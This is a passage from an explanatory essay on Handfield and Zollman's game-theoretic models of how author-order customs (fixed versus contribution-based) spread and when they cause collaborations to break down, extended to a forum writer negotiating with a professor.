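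Handfield and Zollman then let the proposals spread through a population according to how much credit they earn. If p is the share of senior researchers who propose the fixed rule, it changes at the rate

p × (1 − p) × (credit from proposing the fixed rule − credit from proposing the contribution rule)

A similar equation describes the juniors. People change their proposals faster when the difference in credit is larger. Either rule can become a stable custom, and which one does depends partly on who would lose more if a collaboration failed.

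For example, suppose Senior expects to supply 70% of the value and working together adds 10%. If credit is accurate, Senior would get 0.77 from a joint paper and 0.70 from publishing alone, so Senior would gain 0.07 from collaborating, while Junior would gain only 0.03. Senior therefore has the stronger reason to avoid a breakdown, and can always avoid one by proposing the fixed rule, which is compatible with anything Junior proposes. Once enough seniors do this, juniors can safely insist on going first. The custom favours juniors because seniors had more to lose, even if nobody considers it fair.

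It is unclear whether senior researchers have more at stake than junior ones. Senior researchers run more collaborations at once, and their grants depend on steady output, but junior researchers have less secure jobs.

### When does a custom stop people from publishing together?

In their second model, Handfield and Zollman assume that a field already has one rule and that both researchers know how much they contributed. Each then decides whether to publish jointly or publish their own part alone. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the community makes no biased errors. The separate parts are worth 1 in total, and publishing them together adds 5%. Under the fixed rule, the community expects equal contributions, so each author gets 0.525. Under the contribution rule, the community assumes a 60 to 40 split, so the first author gets 0.63 and the second gets 0.42.

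| Actual contributions | Fixed rule | Contribution rule |
|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | They publish together | The second author would get 0.49 alone, so refuses |
| 60% and 40% | The main contributor would get 0.60 alone, so refuses | They publish together |
| 80% and 20% | The main contributor would get 0.80 alone, so refuses | The main contributor would get 0.80 alone, so refuses |

Handfield and Zollman call the first kind of refusal "second contributor resentment" and the others "main contributor resentment". The contribution rule led to fewer failures in most of the situations they tried. The fixed rule did slightly better in some cases where the expected contributions were very unequal and collaboration was fairly valuable.

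Machine learning combines the two rules, since it usually fixes only the supervisor's place. The models have only two authors. They leave out equal-contribution marks, which might prevent some second contributor resentment, and contribution statements, which might help with both kinds of resentment. In a preprint of the paper, Handfield and Zollman (2025) warned that compulsory contribution statements could turn into box-ticking and that one model isn't enough evidence for changing a field's customs.

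#### A forum writer approaches a professor

Handfield and Zollman's first game can be extended to forum writers, though they didn't study them. Suppose a forum writer has designed an experiment and asks a professor whose student could run it to collaborate. The writer insists on being first author because the project wouldn't exist without the idea. The professor wants the first author to be whoever does most of the work. This is the one pairing in the game that prevents a collaboration. If instead the writer accepted an order based on contribution and the professor offered the writer first place, they would easily agree.

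A more likely dispute is over what counts as a contribution. The writer and the professor could both propose the contribution rule, but the professor might count code, experiments and text, while the writer counts the idea as half the project. In the game, both players accept the same measure of contribution, so this pair would collaborate. In reality, they might discover the disagreement only when they write the author list.

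The forum writer is also in a weaker position than either player in the game. When talks fail in the game, each player publishes their own part and receives exact credit for it. But if the writer has already posted the idea, the professor can run the experiment anyway and cite the post, losing only the writer's further help. This may partly explain why Barnett and Cotra received citations instead of authorship, though no public record shows that either asked for more. A writer who looks for collaborators before posting has more to bargain with, but has no public date to prove whose idea it was.

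Case studies and large datasets are unlikely to show how often such disagreements stop a project, because a collaboration that breaks down early produces no author list.
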